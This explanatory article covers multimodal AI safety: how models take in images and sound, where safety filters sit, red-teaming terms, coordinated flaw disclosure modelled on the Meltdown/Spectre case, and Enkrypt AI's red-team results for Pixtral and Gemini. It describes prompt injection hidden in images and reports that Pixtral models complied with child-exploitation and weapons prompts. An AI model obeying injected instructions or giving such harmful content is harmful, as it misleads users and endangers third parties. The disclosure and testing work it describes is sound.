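# Safety standards for multimodal AI and coordinated disclosure of red-team findings

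## Multimodal models, red teaming and the call for shared disclosure

A multimodal model is an AI model that takes in or produces more than one kind of data, such as text, images, audio and video. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Qwen-Omni are examples. Testers keep finding ways to make these models produce harmful output or obey instructions placed in a picture or recording, and the same weakness often affects several companies' models. Software makers have had a routine for shared weaknesses for decades. Whoever finds one tells the affected companies privately, gives them time to fix their products, and then publishes it. AI developers have no settled version of this routine. Since 2024, researchers and some developers have asked for one, and for common safety tests that every model should pass.

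### How a model takes in a picture or a sound

A language model works on a sequence of tokens. For text, a token is a word or part of a word, and the model represents each one as a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. Pictures must also be converted into vectors. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (Harwath, Raj and colleagues, 2026) describes the design most developers use, which has an encoder for each medium, a language model trained on text, and a small connector that joins them.

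Software preprocesses an image before passing it to the encoder. Anthropic's *Vision*, the documentation for sending images to its Claude models, gives exact rules for this step. Claude processes an image in blocks of 28 by 28 pixels, so an image uses ⌈width / 28⌉ × ⌈height / 28⌉ tokens, where the brackets mean rounding up. An image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels uses 36 × 36 = 1,296 tokens. If an image exceeds the model's limit, the software normally shrinks it first. In Anthropic's example, a scanned A4 page of 1,075 by 1,520 pixels would use 2,145 tokens, so for models with a limit of 1,568 the software reduces it to 924 by 1,307 pixels and then adds an empty strip to fill the last row of blocks.

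Shrinking an image can make its text harder to read and can give the model a slightly different picture from the one a person checks on a screen. OpenAI also resizes images and cuts them into patches, by rules that vary with the model. The same file can therefore become different inputs to two companies' models, so anyone who reports that one image defeats both has to demonstrate it on each.

The encoder then turns the blocks into vectors that carry information about the content, such as objects or printed letters. *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025) presents an open model in which a "projector" (the blueprint's connector) maps these vectors into the space the language model uses for words. The language model combines them with the user's text and writes the answer.

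Sound is processed in a similar way. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes software that resamples a recording to 16,000 measurements a second and converts it to a spectrogram, a table of how much energy the sound has in each of 128 frequency bands, with a new column every 10 milliseconds. The encoder condenses every sixteen columns into one vector covering about 160 milliseconds, so a ten-second voice message becomes about 62 vectors. For video, the system interleaves the picture and sound vectors and adds time stamps as ordinary text, so the language model receives everything as one sequence.

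A few recent models have no separate encoder. Google's Gemma-4 12B passes each 48-by-48-pixel patch, or each 40 milliseconds of raw sound, through a single linear transformation and into the language model. Harwath and colleagues fed it 1,000 speech recordings, changed the text and picture that accompanied each one, and measured how much the model's internal representation of the speech changed. On a scale where 1 means no change, similarity stayed well above 0.9 through the first 12 of 48 layers and then fell. So the early layers act as an encoder, and the picture, sound and words mostly start to affect one another in later layers. In either design, the language model combines the meanings of the different inputs, so a check on the text alone before it enters the model can't catch their combined meaning.

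### Where the safeguards sit

Developers add some safeguards during training. They filter the data, as OpenAI reports doing in *Sora 2*, the system card (the safety document that accompanies a release) for its video generator. They also train models to refuse certain requests.

Other safeguards operate outside the model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5*, a September 2026 system card for an image generator, describes several checks in sequence. OpenAI refuses some requests before they reach the generator. A multimodal monitoring model then examines all input text and images and blocks generation if any of it breaks the rules. The same monitor checks the finished picture before the user sees it.

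A filter that reads only text would pass the question "What does this say?" whatever the attached picture contained. Combinations of text and image are harder to judge. The caption "This is where you belong" is a compliment over a photograph of a concert stage and an insult over a photograph of a rubbish tip, but a filter that checked the words and the photograph separately would flag neither. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026), which presents a filter for both media, criticises its text-only predecessors on the grounds that harmful intent can depend on how image and text interact, or sit in the image itself. OpenAI's moderation for Sora 2 covers prompts, video frames and transcripts of the audio, among other things. A transcript doesn't record the sound of a voice, so a filter with only the transcript could not tell whom a clip imitates.

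Filters that accept images can still perform poorly on them. *SingGuard* (2026) compares how well filters judge whether a picture, given without text, breaks a policy. It uses the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of unsafe pictures caught. Llama Guard 3 Vision, a Meta filter that accepts images, averaged 0.47 over six sets of pictures, with 0.19 on violence and 0.0025 on weapons. SingGuard's own mid-sized model averaged 0.91. The makers of a competing product ran this comparison, and a photograph of a weapon does not break every company's policy, so part of the gap may come from different rules rather than poor recognition. Even so, the Meta filter would have been almost useless to a developer who relied on it to spot weapons in photographs.

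### Red teaming and its terms

Developers look for such gaps by red teaming, which means attacking a system, with permission or in good faith, to find its weaknesses before others do. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) describes how the practice came to AI from the military and cybersecurity.

A cookery app might have an assistant that answers questions about food, accepts photographs, and must not reveal the answer to the weekly quiz. If the developer invites ten outsiders to spend an afternoon trying to get the answer out of it, that is red teaming. A wording that works is a jailbreak, an input that makes a model produce what its safeguards should block. If the same wording also gets out everything else the assistant should withhold, it is a universal jailbreak. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) single out universal jailbreaks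 as a concern and note that testers have found them even in the most advanced models.

In a prompt injection, a model follows instructions hidden in material it reads, such as an image or a web page. Unlike in a jailbreak, where the user is the attacker, the user is more often the victim. For example, a user might photograph a restaurant menu and ask the assistant to translate it, not knowing that a line at the foot of the menu tells any AI to praise the soup. If the assistant follows that instruction, the user receives advertising presented as the assistant's own response.

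"Vulnerability" and "flaw" overlap, but the difference determines which reports a company will accept. A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can exploit to break a system's security. The catalogue that software companies use for known vulnerabilities requires harm to confidentiality (secrets leak), integrity (data change) or availability (the service stops). If a mistake in a cookery app lets one customer open another's shopping list, that is a vulnerability. A jailbreak fits this definition poorly because it may harm a third person without leaking anyone's data or stopping the service. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) therefore proposed the broader term "flaw", meaning any unexpected model behaviour outside the intent and scope of its design. An assistant that mistakes every lime for a lemon has a flaw, even though nobody attacked it.

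The broader term is harder to apply because everyone expects such models to make some mistakes. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter, where a report of one missed email helps hardly anybody but a report of an easy way to get past the filter is valuable. Deciding where a report falls between those two takes judgement, and a company can always reply that the error is within normal limits.

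A red-team finding consists of a weakness and the evidence others need to reproduce it. For a model, that evidence is usually statistical, because the same input to an unchanged model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Testers report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the prohibited output. They may also test for transfer, meaning whether an attack made for one model also works on another.

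### Coordinated disclosure in five steps

Coordinated disclosure means telling the affected developers privately first, allowing time for a fix, and then publishing.

1. A tester finds a weakness and records the input, the model, the date and how often the attack worked.
2. The tester reports it privately. An embargo begins, an agreed period during which those who know of the flaw do not publish it. In software the usual length has been a few months, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Some companies run a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reports. Some testers also have a safe harbour, a promise or legal rule that protects good-faith work from punishment.
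3. The developer fixes the problem, sooner or later depending on its severity score, a rating of how dangerous it is.
4. Developer and tester repeat the attack to verify the fix.
5. They publish what was wrong and what has changed.

Steps three and four are the hardest to carry out for AI models. A programmer can often fix conventional software by correcting a faulty line of code, but Cattell and colleagues point out that fixing a model may require retraining it, changing its architecture or even redefining what it is for. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are even harder to fix because the developer can release a better version but cannot recall or patch copies people have already downloaded.

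A fix is hard to verify when the attack works only some of the time. If an attack succeeds in three attempts out of ten and the attempts are independent, five failures in a row will happen about one time in six (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17) even if the developer has changed nothing. It takes nine straight failures to bring that probability below 5%, and many more for an attack that rarely succeeds. Online services are even harder for outsiders to check, because they often cannot see which version is running and cannot reproduce the old behaviour once the developer has changed the model.

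The five steps also assume that a flaw affects only one developer. When a flaw transfers to other developers' models, the tester has to reach all the affected developers, and the first company to publish exposes the rest. The software industry addresses this problem with a coordinator, a neutral body that receives a report, notifies every affected developer and arranges publication. The processor flaws Meltdown and Spectre were a hard test of this approach.

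### The call for common standards

People disagreed about whether to publish red-team findings at all before anyone had built a coordinated disclosure system for AI. In *No Safety Without Standards*, a March 2024 essay for the website Tech Policy Press, Lee (2024) wrote that publishing these findings lets outsiders hold companies to account and helps others make safer models, but may also give attackers "a blueprint for exploitation". Lee compared this with research on biological hazards, where open sharing by individual scientists can endanger everyone.

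Both concerns are sound, and how to weigh them depends largely on whether a fix exists. If a developer can repair a model within weeks, a short embargo removes most of the published attack's usefulness to attackers and does the public little harm. No embargo is long enough to repair every copy of an open-weight model, but withholding the finding leaves the people who run those copies unaware of the danger. The practical question for these models is how much detail to publish, since a warning can be useful without the exact input.

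Lee proposed a central body. Under the American executive order then in force, companies would send it their red-team results and a log of what they had done in response. The body would then compare how much each model helps with dangerous tasks beyond what a motivated person could do with the internet alone. She also suggested tiers of reporting so that members of the public could submit findings voluntarily.

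Anthropic's *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (2024) followed on 12 June and focused on testing. Developers probe for the same threat with different techniques, or use the same technique differently, so nobody can objectively compare the safety of their systems. Anthropic asked for established practices and standards, and listed the methods it had tried, including multimodal red teaming. Before it released the Claude 3 models, which accept images and answer in text, its staff and outside testers had tried harmful image and text inputs. AIwire's *Anthropic Talks Red Teaming for AI* (2024) relays the trade-offs Anthropic saw in this method. Multimodal red teaming tests the whole system at once, including its filters, but it needs scarce experts in fields such as weapons and exposes testers to graphic images instead of only text.

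The post ended with five recommendations to policymakers: funding for the US standards agency NIST to write common practices, funding for independent testing bodies, a certified market in red-teaming services, access for vetted outside testers, and company policies that tie red teaming to decisions about building and releasing new models. None involves developers sharing findings with rivals. Lazzaro (2024), in *Anthropic calls for AI red teaming to be standardized*, nevertheless read the post as part of the ongoing debate over disclosure, and AIwire discussed it alongside Lee's dilemma, so the two subjects have been linked since.

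Researchers proposed ways to report and share findings. Cattell and colleagues wanted an independent panel to settle disputes over what counts as a flaw. Participants in a 2024 workshop asked for standardised flaw reports, and Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* traces the later work to that workshop. In March 2025, *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) announced a paper by 34 authors on protecting outside testers and coordinating their reports. In July 2026, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre released a demonstration of FLARE-AI, a tool for sending one report to every affected organisation, in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026). A month later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave called for a central clearinghouse for jailbreaks.

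There are several proposals, and they differ in scope. Anthropic wrote about how to test, Lee about what companies should hand over, Cattell and colleagues about all kinds of flaws, including bias, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave about jailbreaks. None of them deals only with multimodal models.

Calls for safer multimodal AI include two separate demands, one for common tests that every model should pass and one for a common way to share what tests find. The tests have to be the same for everybody and open enough that outsiders trust the scores, whereas a new finding has to stay private until the developers have a fix. Neither can replace the other, because a model can do well on the tests and still be vulnerable to an attack that nobody thought to include, and even the best reporting system would not show a hospital which of two models to buy.

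Anthropic described how its experts begin with improvised attacks, gradually standardise them, and then have a language model write hundreds or thousands of variations for an automated test. If one developer shared a finding after fixing the flaw, every developer could add it to their tests in the same way. Without sharing, each company can build its tests only from public attacks and those found by its own testers or by outsiders who happened to write to it.

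## Meltdown and Spectre: how software makers handled a flaw they shared

On 1 June 2017, Google security researcher Jann Horn and his team reported to Intel, AMD and Arm that a program could read secret data by exploiting the way their processors save time. The three companies are competitors with different designs, but all three had some form of the weakness. Over the next seven months, a slowly growing group of companies worked on repairs in secret. They planned to publish on 9 January 2018 but had to publish on 3 January because outsiders had worked out much of the story. The case is the main precedent for handling a weakness that several AI developers share, and it arose in an industry that already had written disclosure rules.

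### What the researchers found

A processor often has to wait for data before it can determine which instruction comes next. In the meantime, it predicts the next instructions and starts running them, which engineers call speculative execution. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the data it fetched stays in the cache, a small, fast memory. An attacker's program can trigger a wrong prediction that makes the processor access secret data, then infer the secret by measuring which items load quickly.

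Horn (2018) described three variants. The first two became known as Spectre and the third as Meltdown. On one Intel processor, an ordinary program using the first variant read the memory of the kernel (the core of the operating system) at about 2,000 bytes a second. At that speed, an attacker who knows where a 30-character password is stored can read it in about 15 milliseconds. Another attack ran inside a virtual machine, the kind of simulated computer that cloud companies rent out, and read the memory of the physical computer hosting it at about 1,500 bytes a second. Cloud companies were therefore most at risk, since their customers share machines with strangers.

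Meltdown affected most Intel processors and some Arm designs but apparently none of AMD's, according to Communications of the ACM's *When Performance Is Pursued Above All*, while Spectre affected a much wider range of chips. Horn credits ten other people with reporting the problems before publication. One was Michael Schwarz of Graz University of Technology, whose team independently finished a working attack on 3 December 2017, six months into the embargo, and emailed Intel at once. He waited nine days for an answer, according to Changelog's *Keeping Spectre Secret*, which cites The Verge.

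### The quarrel over full disclosure, and the rules that came out of it

In November 1988 a self-copying program, the Morris worm, disabled a good part of the early internet. The US Defense Department's research agency responded by funding the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. Anyone who found a flaw could report it to CERT/CC, which would pass the report to the product's vendor. In its early years CERT/CC generally published nothing until the vendor had a fix. Many system administrators suspected that vendors used the silence to delay fixes. In 1993 Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a mailing list whose members posted flaws in full, often with working attack code.

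Supporters of this "full disclosure" argued that attackers often knew about a flaw already, that users could not defend themselves against a flaw they had not been told about, and that vendors acted only when embarrassed. Vendors answered that most attackers could not find flaws themselves and used what researchers published. In 2001, a year when worms spread through known holes in Microsoft's products, Scott Culp, a security manager at the company, called full disclosure "information anarchy".

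Both sides had a point, and the compromise was that researchers keep quiet only until a deadline, so a vendor that does nothing no longer gains from their silence. CERT/CC adopted this rule in 2000. By default it publishes 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists, and changes the date only in unusual cases. Project Zero, the Google team that Horn worked for, looks for unknown flaws in any company's products and has given vendors 90 days since it started in 2014.

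In July 2025, Project Zero changed its policy again, on a trial basis. Within a week of reporting a flaw, it now announces the vendor, the product and the date the 90 days end, but still withholds the technical details. The change is meant to help companies that build on other companies' components and often learn late that they have an update to pass on. Under that rule, the public would have known in early June 2017 that there was a flaw in processors from three companies. Hospitals and small cloud firms could have prepared, but other researchers would also have known which products to examine.

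Two international standards set out what vendors should do. ISO/IEC 29147 covers communication with outsiders, such as receiving reports and publishing advisories, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers internal work, from checking a report to releasing a fix. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) published guidelines for flaws that affect several vendors in June 2017, the same month as Horn's report. It advised companies to build relationships beforehand, prepare for leaks and use a coordinator where appropriate. CERT/CC published its own guide that August.

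The companies therefore had plenty of advice, but little of it had been tested on a case this large. Manion (2018), in *Written Testimony of Art Manion*, told the US Senate that disclosure between one researcher and one vendor was "largely a solved problem" but disclosure among many vendors was not. Manion managed CERT/CC's technical work on vulnerabilities and co-edited both ISO standards.

### Who learned of the flaws, and when

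Google's Project Zero reports a flaw only to the companies responsible for the flawed product, and it makes no exception for Google. About a third of the way through its email to the chip companies, it wrote that it had told nobody else, including Google, and that they had to decide whom to tell. The chip companies missed that passage. They notified Microsoft and others but assumed that Google already knew. Matt Linton of Google's incident response team learned of the flaws only in mid-July, 45 days after the report, as he explained in TechTarget's *Meltdown and Spectre disclosure suffered "extraordinary miscommunication"* (2018).

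A Linux maintainer's slides for the Kernel Recipes conference (2019) list the later disclosures. Microsoft, Apple and others heard about the flaw in August. Red Hat and SUSE, which distribute versions of Linux, heard in September but could not talk to each other, and Intel gave each a separate team. The kernel's own maintainers received a partial account in October. One of them, Greg Kroah-Hartman, told an audience that some kernel developers first heard rumours on 25 October, and only because another large operating system vendor had pressed Intel to tell them. According to his account in eWeek, Intel never told Oracle.

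Kroah-Hartman contrasted keeping the Linux distributors apart with the usual process, in which a kernel security team brings in the right people and gets the distributors to work on the same fix. The separation lowered the chance of a leak, but it also prevented the people who knew Linux best from checking one another's work.

In a letter to Congress, Intel defended telling only a few companies about the flaw. Because Intel sells components, it needed computer makers and cloud companies to test and install the fixes, and it gave them the information to do so once the fixes were far enough along. Intel (2018) argued that telling more companies would not have produced fixes any faster and would have made a leak more likely.

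Software makers without advance notice started work on 3 January. According to O'Reilly's description of a conference talk by two DigitalOcean employees, the big cloud companies had advance notice and DigitalOcean, a smaller competitor, did not. DragonFly BSD, a small open-source operating system, had none either, yet its developers had fixes within about 48 hours. With private notice, they could have had the fixes ready on the day of publication. Sherrill (2018), in *Intel vulnerability discussion*, concluded that they could have had them almost six months sooner, but that goes too far, because DragonFly could not have released a fix in July without revealing the flaw, and by January its developers could work from explanations that others had published.

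Manion explained that coordinators sometimes withhold notice from a vendor whose own policy conflicts with the embargo, and he thought this might have happened with Meltdown and Spectre. CERT/CC, which exists to coordinate such cases, learned of the flaws from the public announcements.

### Why the embargo broke six days early

Project Zero's usual 90-day deadline would have fallen on 30 August 2017. Google extended it twice, first to 3 January 2018 and then to 9 January, according to AMD in Silicon Republic's *Intel explains Meltdown and Spectre strategy to US authorities*. That made the planned embargo 222 days long, almost five times CERT/CC's default.

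The repairs exposed the flaw while it was still meant to be secret. Linux developers work in public, and in October they posted patches that separate the kernel's memory from that of ordinary programs. The change slows computers down, so people wondered why the developers were rushing to adopt it. One observer, quoted by Willison (2018), thought it looked like "a security patch being readied under pressure from a deadline". In November the researcher Alex Ionescu found the same change in a test version of Windows. On 26 December an AMD engineer asked the Linux developers, on a public mailing list, to leave AMD's chips out of the change. His stated reason, that the chips did not let speculative execution reach protected memory, revealed roughly what the flaw was.

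The Register, a technology news site, published the story on 2 January. The companies disclosed the flaw the next day, and Google (2018) said it did not wait until the 9th because of existing reports and growing speculation.

Two other famous flaws show what keeps an embargo intact. Early in 2008 Dan Kaminsky found a weakness in the domain name system (DNS), which turns website names into numerical addresses. An attacker could use the weakness to send visitors to a false site. Engineers from the main vendors met in person at Microsoft in March and released their patches together on 8 July. Nothing leaked before then, in part because the group was small and worked mostly on private code. They had also chosen a fix that made many attacks harder at once, so reading the patch did not reveal the particular flaw. Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate about the flaw for another month,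 until he could present the details. They held off for 13 days, until one researcher published a guess and a security firm that knew the details confirmed it by mistake.

Heartbleed was a mistake in OpenSSL, free software that a large share of websites used for encryption. A Google engineer told the OpenSSL developers about it on 1 April 2014, and within days the Finnish company Codenomicon had found it too. OpenSSL published the fix on 7 April. Some large firms had already patched their systems, but most website operators learned of the flaw that day. An embargo is much less useful once a second party has found the flaw, because nobody can tell how many others have also found it. OpenSSL could publish quickly because the fix was only a few lines long.

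Disclosure of Meltdown and Spectre was hard to coordinate because many companies were involved, part of the repair had to happen in public, the repair noticeably slowed computers, and several teams were investigating the same flaws. Manion told the senators that a long embargo was unlikely to hold in such a large case. In CERT/CC's experience, the more parties a case involves, the shorter the embargo has to be. But the cases with the most parties usually need the most time.

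### Catalogue numbers, severity scores and faulty patches

When the companies published, they could at least refer to the flaws by shared identifiers. Since 1999 the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list has given each known vulnerability an identifier containing a year and a number. The American non-profit MITRE manages the list and authorises other organisations to issue identifiers for products in their own field. Meltdown is CVE-2017-5754, and the two Spectre variants are CVE-2017-5753 and CVE-2017-5715. A hospital can search for an identifier and find every vendor's advice on the same flaw, whatever each vendor calls it. As Cattell and colleagues describe, a full entry in the US National Vulnerability Database now also includes a severity score and standard names for the affected products and the type of weakness.

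The score comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which FIRST maintains. It runs from 0 to 10. Version 3, the one in use in 2018, adds a figure for how easy the attack is to one for the damage it does. The database rated Meltdown as an attack that requires running code on the machine (0.55), is complicated (0.44), needs an ordinary user's access (0.68) and needs no help from the victim (0.85):

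Ease of attack = 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.44 × 0.68 × 0.85 ≈ 1.15

The loss of confidentiality is high, which counts as 0.56, and there is no loss of integrity or availability. Since the attack crosses from one security zone into another, and leaving out a term too small to matter here, the rest of the calculation is:

Damage = 7.52 × (0.56 − 0.029) ≈ 3.99

Score = 1.08 × (1.15 + 3.99) ≈ 5.55, rounded up to 5.6

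That score counts as "medium". Both Spectre variants also received 5.6, and Heartbleed received only 5.0 under the previous version of the formula. The base score rates a flaw on one system and doesn't reflect how many systems have it. The rating is reasonable for a home computer, and Manion thought public attention arguably exceeded the actual risk. But the rating is much too low for a cloud company with thousands of customers on shared machines. Anyone who decided what to patch first by score alone would have put these flaws behind hundreds of others.

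Patching had its own risks. By 9 January Microsoft had patches for 41 of its 45 supported versions of Windows, according to Communications of the ACM, a speed that owed a lot to months of preparation. But Manion listed several failures. Intel's updates made computers unstable, and one of Microsoft's stopped some AMD machines from starting. The first Meltdown patch for Windows 7 and Server 2008 let any user read the kernel's memory and take complete control of the computer, which was worse than the original flaw. Manion blamed the difficulty of the technology and, in some cases, lack of time. A longer embargo would not necessarily have helped, because the companies under it could test only on their own systems.

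### What Congress asked

On 24 January 2018 four Republican leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee wrote to the heads of Intel, AMD, Arm, Apple, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. They asked who had proposed the embargo and why, when the companies had informed CERT/CC and its government counterpart US-CERT, whether anyone had analysed its effects on critical infrastructure and other technology firms, and what the companies had learned. According to Nextgov's *House panel probes Meltdown, Spectre embargo* (2018), they also asked why other affected sectors, such as health care, had received no notice. CyberScoop reported that they also questioned embargoes on security flaws in general.

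The answers agreed on most points. SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers* reports that Project Zero set the embargo after consulting the companies, and that none of the seven told CERT/CC or US-CERT before 3 January. Intel described its conduct as standard practice under the ISO standard and CERT/CC's guide. It also argued that most industrial control systems faced little risk because they don't run untrusted programs. That argument is reasonable for a power station's controllers, but it doesn't cover a hospital's office computers or the cloud services the hospital rents.

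The Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing on 11 July. Its chairman, John Thune, said that only IBM had reported contacting the US government before publication, and that Intel had declined to testify, according to MeriTalk. Senators were particularly unhappy about reports that Intel had told customers, including Chinese companies, before it told the US government. Thune still preferred to avoid legislation, according to Nextgov's *Senators vexed by slow pace of Spectre/Meltdown disclosures* (2018). Legal duties to report software flaws have since grown in Europe and the United States.

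Intel told the House committee that it had planned to brief governments shortly before 9 January, but that the leak came first. Manion similarly noted that a Microsoft programme warns qualified governments five days before the company publishes a flaw, and this one became public six days early. He also acknowledged that vendors had difficulty deciding which governments to tell, since a government can be both a customer and a regulator, and may use a flaw for attack instead of defence.

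Manion called the process "reasonably successful" but thought the companies had put too much weight on preventing leaks. He would have told more vendors and warned infrastructure operators before publication. In his experience CERT/CC could notify more widely at a tolerable risk, as it had seen only a few leaks in 30 years and tens of thousands of cases. But he was speaking for an organisation that the companies had left out, and few of those cases can have been as valuable to attackers as this one. He doubted that a single global coordinator could handle the volume and preferred a more formal network, built on the links CERT/CC already had with national centres in Japan, Finland and the Netherlands.

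Thune and Greg Walden, chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, sent follow-up questions to CERT/CC, which replied on 26 July. In December the committee's *Cybersecurity Strategy Report* (2018), written by its majority staff, made coordinated disclosure its first priority, but Congress left the system voluntary after spending most of a year on the case.

### Where AI models differ

Software disclosure depends on some agreement about what a product should do. That was disputed even for the chips, as Intel's first response emphasised that they were "operating as designed". This was true in a narrow sense, because the designers had specified what results a program should get and paid little attention to traces in the cache. But nobody claimed that one cloud customer should be able to read another's passwords. People disagree far more about what an AI model should refuse. Cattell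 and colleagues give the example of Facebook's moderation models, which enforce a long rulebook for billions of people. A submitter can make an ordinary error look damning, and the company can reject a valid report by citing figures that no outsider can verify.

Testers also find it harder to show that a model has improved. Horn's attacks relied on delicate timing, but on a vulnerable machine they revealed the contents of protected memory, and a sound patch stopped that. When a jailbreak works only some of the time, testers have no such clear result to check, and even a real improvement may not help much. If retraining cuts the jailbreak's success rate from 30% to 20%, an attacker who can make ten independent attempts still has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of succeeding at least once, compared with 97% before.

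The CVE catalogue doesn't fit machine-learning flaws well either. In 2024, Cattell and colleagues named only two CVE entries for machine-learning systems, and one of those concerned an attack that ran an intruder's code, which is a conventional vulnerability. When researchers found a way past Cylance's machine-learning malware detector, CERT/CC published a note about the flaw, but it received no CVE number. CERT/CC has since handled jailbreaks that affect several AI services. CVSS has a deeper problem, because a jailbreak that produces instructions for a weapon may do no damage to confidentiality, integrity or availability, and the formula then gives a score of zero however easy the attack is.

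Hosted AI models are easier to fix than chips. Intel's fixes had to go through computer makers and operating system vendors to reach millions of owners, who then had to install them. A company that runs its model on its own servers can change it for everybody in an afternoon, which removes one of the main reasons for a long embargo. Open-weight models are closer to processors, or even harder to fix, because their developers cannot count the copies.

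Manion distinguishes horizontal from vertical supply chains, which helps in deciding whom to tell about a flaw. In a horizontal chain, several vendors each have to repair their own product. In a vertical one, a single vendor makes the fix and others pass it on. Meltdown and Spectre involved both, as does a jailbreak that transfers between models. Each developer has to retrain or filter its own model, and the companies that have built products on those models have to test the result. Manion would notify the original makers first, then the vendors that build on their products, and only in rare cases the operators of critical services.

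Defenders of the analogy can reasonably answer the objection that nobody can truly fix a model by pointing out that software did not truly fix these processors either. Updates blocked or hindered the known attacks, but Manion told the Senate that a full solution for most of the variants would require new hardware. By then researchers had published three further variants, and Schneier (2018) reported seven more attacks that November in *More Spectre/Meltdown-Like Attacks*. The companies still gained from coordinating, because they had defences ready for many users when the details became public.

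Spectre is a closer parallel to AI jailbreaks than Meltdown is. Separating the kernel's memory dealt with Meltdown effectively, though it reduced speed. Spectre was a family of attacks, and programmers had to find and protect the risky places in their code one by one. Paul Kocher, one of its discoverers, called this very hard to test, because a program with a mistake in its protection still runs normally. A developer who trains a model to refuse one jailbreak has the same difficulty, since the model answers ordinary questions normally whether or not a slightly reworded version of the jailbreak still works.

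"Publish when it is fixed" is not a usable rule for an embargo if there is never a clear moment when the repair is complete, because the developer could always ask for another month. A date that everyone knows from the start, like CERT/CC's 45 days, avoids that argument, but somebody still has to decide how much detail to publish if the defence is only partial when the date arrives.

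## Pixtral, Gemini and AILuminate: testing image and audio models against a common standard

The French developer Mistral lets anyone download its Pixtral models, which take in pictures and text and answer in text, so no defence can reach every copy. On 8 May 2025 Enkrypt AI, a Boston company, published a test in which two of these models complied with most of its harmful requests. Enkrypt reported that they were 60 times more likely than two American competitors to produce text about the sexual exploitation of children. That figure is hard to interpret, partly because testers had no agreed way to measure how well a model resists attack. MLCommons, an industry consortium, and the research non-profit FAR.AI have since tried to supply one.

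### Enkrypt AI's test of two Pixtral models

Enkrypt AI's *Multimodal Mistral Red Teaming Report* (2025) covers Pixtral-Large (version 25.02), accessed through Amazon's cloud, and Pixtral-12b, accessed through Mistral's platform. The testers compared them with OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They wrote 500 prompts about child sexual exploitation, including grooming and blackmail, and 200 about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

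They then turned each prompt into an image-text pair. In its press release, Enkrypt AI (2025) explained that the harmful instruction was inside the image file and the visible text seemed harmless. The models answered only in text, so the legal limits on producing abuse images during a test did not apply.

Human reviewers helped assess the answers and counted one as unsafe if the model complied (even implicitly), used suggestive language or failed to break off. Applying these criteria takes judgement. In the sample answers, for example, both Pixtral models said their advice on approaching a child was for awareness or prevention, then gave it anyway.

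On average, 68% of the prompts produced harmful content, rising to 90% for weapons. Enkrypt AI rated Pixtral-Large as 60 times more vulnerable than either competitor on child exploitation. For weapons, it gave a ratio of 40 times in the summary and 18 times in the detailed results, without reconciling them. The press release combined them as "18-40 times".

A Mistral spokesperson told Euronews Next that the company "has a zero tolerance policy on child safety" and would examine the results in detail (Davies, 2025, *Mistral AI models '60 times more prone' to generate child sexual exploitation*). The spokesperson added that Mistral was working with Thorn, a non-profit that builds technology to protect children, on red teaming for abuse material. Thorn told the reporter that it was not then working with Mistral on any red teaming, although the two were in discussions. Mistral had earlier joined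 Thorn and other companies in a set of child-safety principles, which include keeping abuse material out of training data. The spokesperson may have meant that wider partnership, which is not a joint red-teaming project.

Enkrypt AI sells a platform that detects and removes such threats, and its report recommends continuous automated red teaming, filters that adjust to context, and live monitoring. The company therefore has a reason to prefer an alarming number, though that doesn't make the test wrong. Outsiders can't easily check the result because Enkrypt AI, with good reason, withheld all but one of its exploitation prompts. Readers have to trust its choice of prompts and its reviewers.

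### What "60 times" means when the other number is near zero

If one model fails 60 times as often as another, the safer one fails at most 1.7% of the time (100% ÷ 60), or on eight of 500 prompts. The ratio therefore depends heavily on how reviewers judged a handful of answers from GPT-4o or Claude.

Enkrypt AI's text states the ratio but not the competitors' rates, so the example below uses invented but plausible numbers. The less safe model gives 300 unsafe answers to 500 prompts, and only the safer model's count changes.

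| Unsafe answers, weaker model | Unsafe answers, safer model | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 (60%) | 10 (2%) | 30 times | 58 points |
| 300 (60%) | 5 (1%) | 60 times | 59 points |
| 300 (60%) | 3 (0.6%) | 100 times | 59.4 points |
| 300 (60%) | 0 (0%) | undefined | 60 points |

If a reviewer changes their mind about two answers, "60 times" becomes "100 times", while the difference in percentage points hardly changes. Chance has a similar effect. A model that fails on 5 of 500 prompts could have a true failure rate of about 0.3% to 2.3%, at 95% confidence, so the true ratio could be about 26 to 185.

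The same arithmetic may explain the two weapons ratios. If the Pixtral rate is 90%, a ratio of 18 means that the competitors failed on 5% of 200 prompts, or ten answers. A ratio of 40 means 2.25%, or four or five answers. A difference of only about five answers may therefore have produced two ratios that would look very different to readers.

Enkrypt AI's finding would be serious without any ratio, because two publicly available models complied with most of the requests. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found the same weakness when it repeated a fixed set of attacks on successive releases from four model families, eight releases in all. The Pixtral models were consistently the most vulnerable. Pixtral Large had an attack success rate of 0.60 on text-only prompts, a little over twice GPT-5's rate of about 0.27, which was similar with or without images. The competitor was a newer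 model and the prompts were different, so this doesn't refute Enkrypt's ratio of 60, but it does show how much the ratio depends on the test.

### Gemini by medium

In July 2025 Enkrypt AI (2025) published results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. This time it gave the rates themselves, separately for text alone and for text with an image.

| Attacks | Model | Text only | Text and image |
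|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | Flash | 14.33% | 31.25% |
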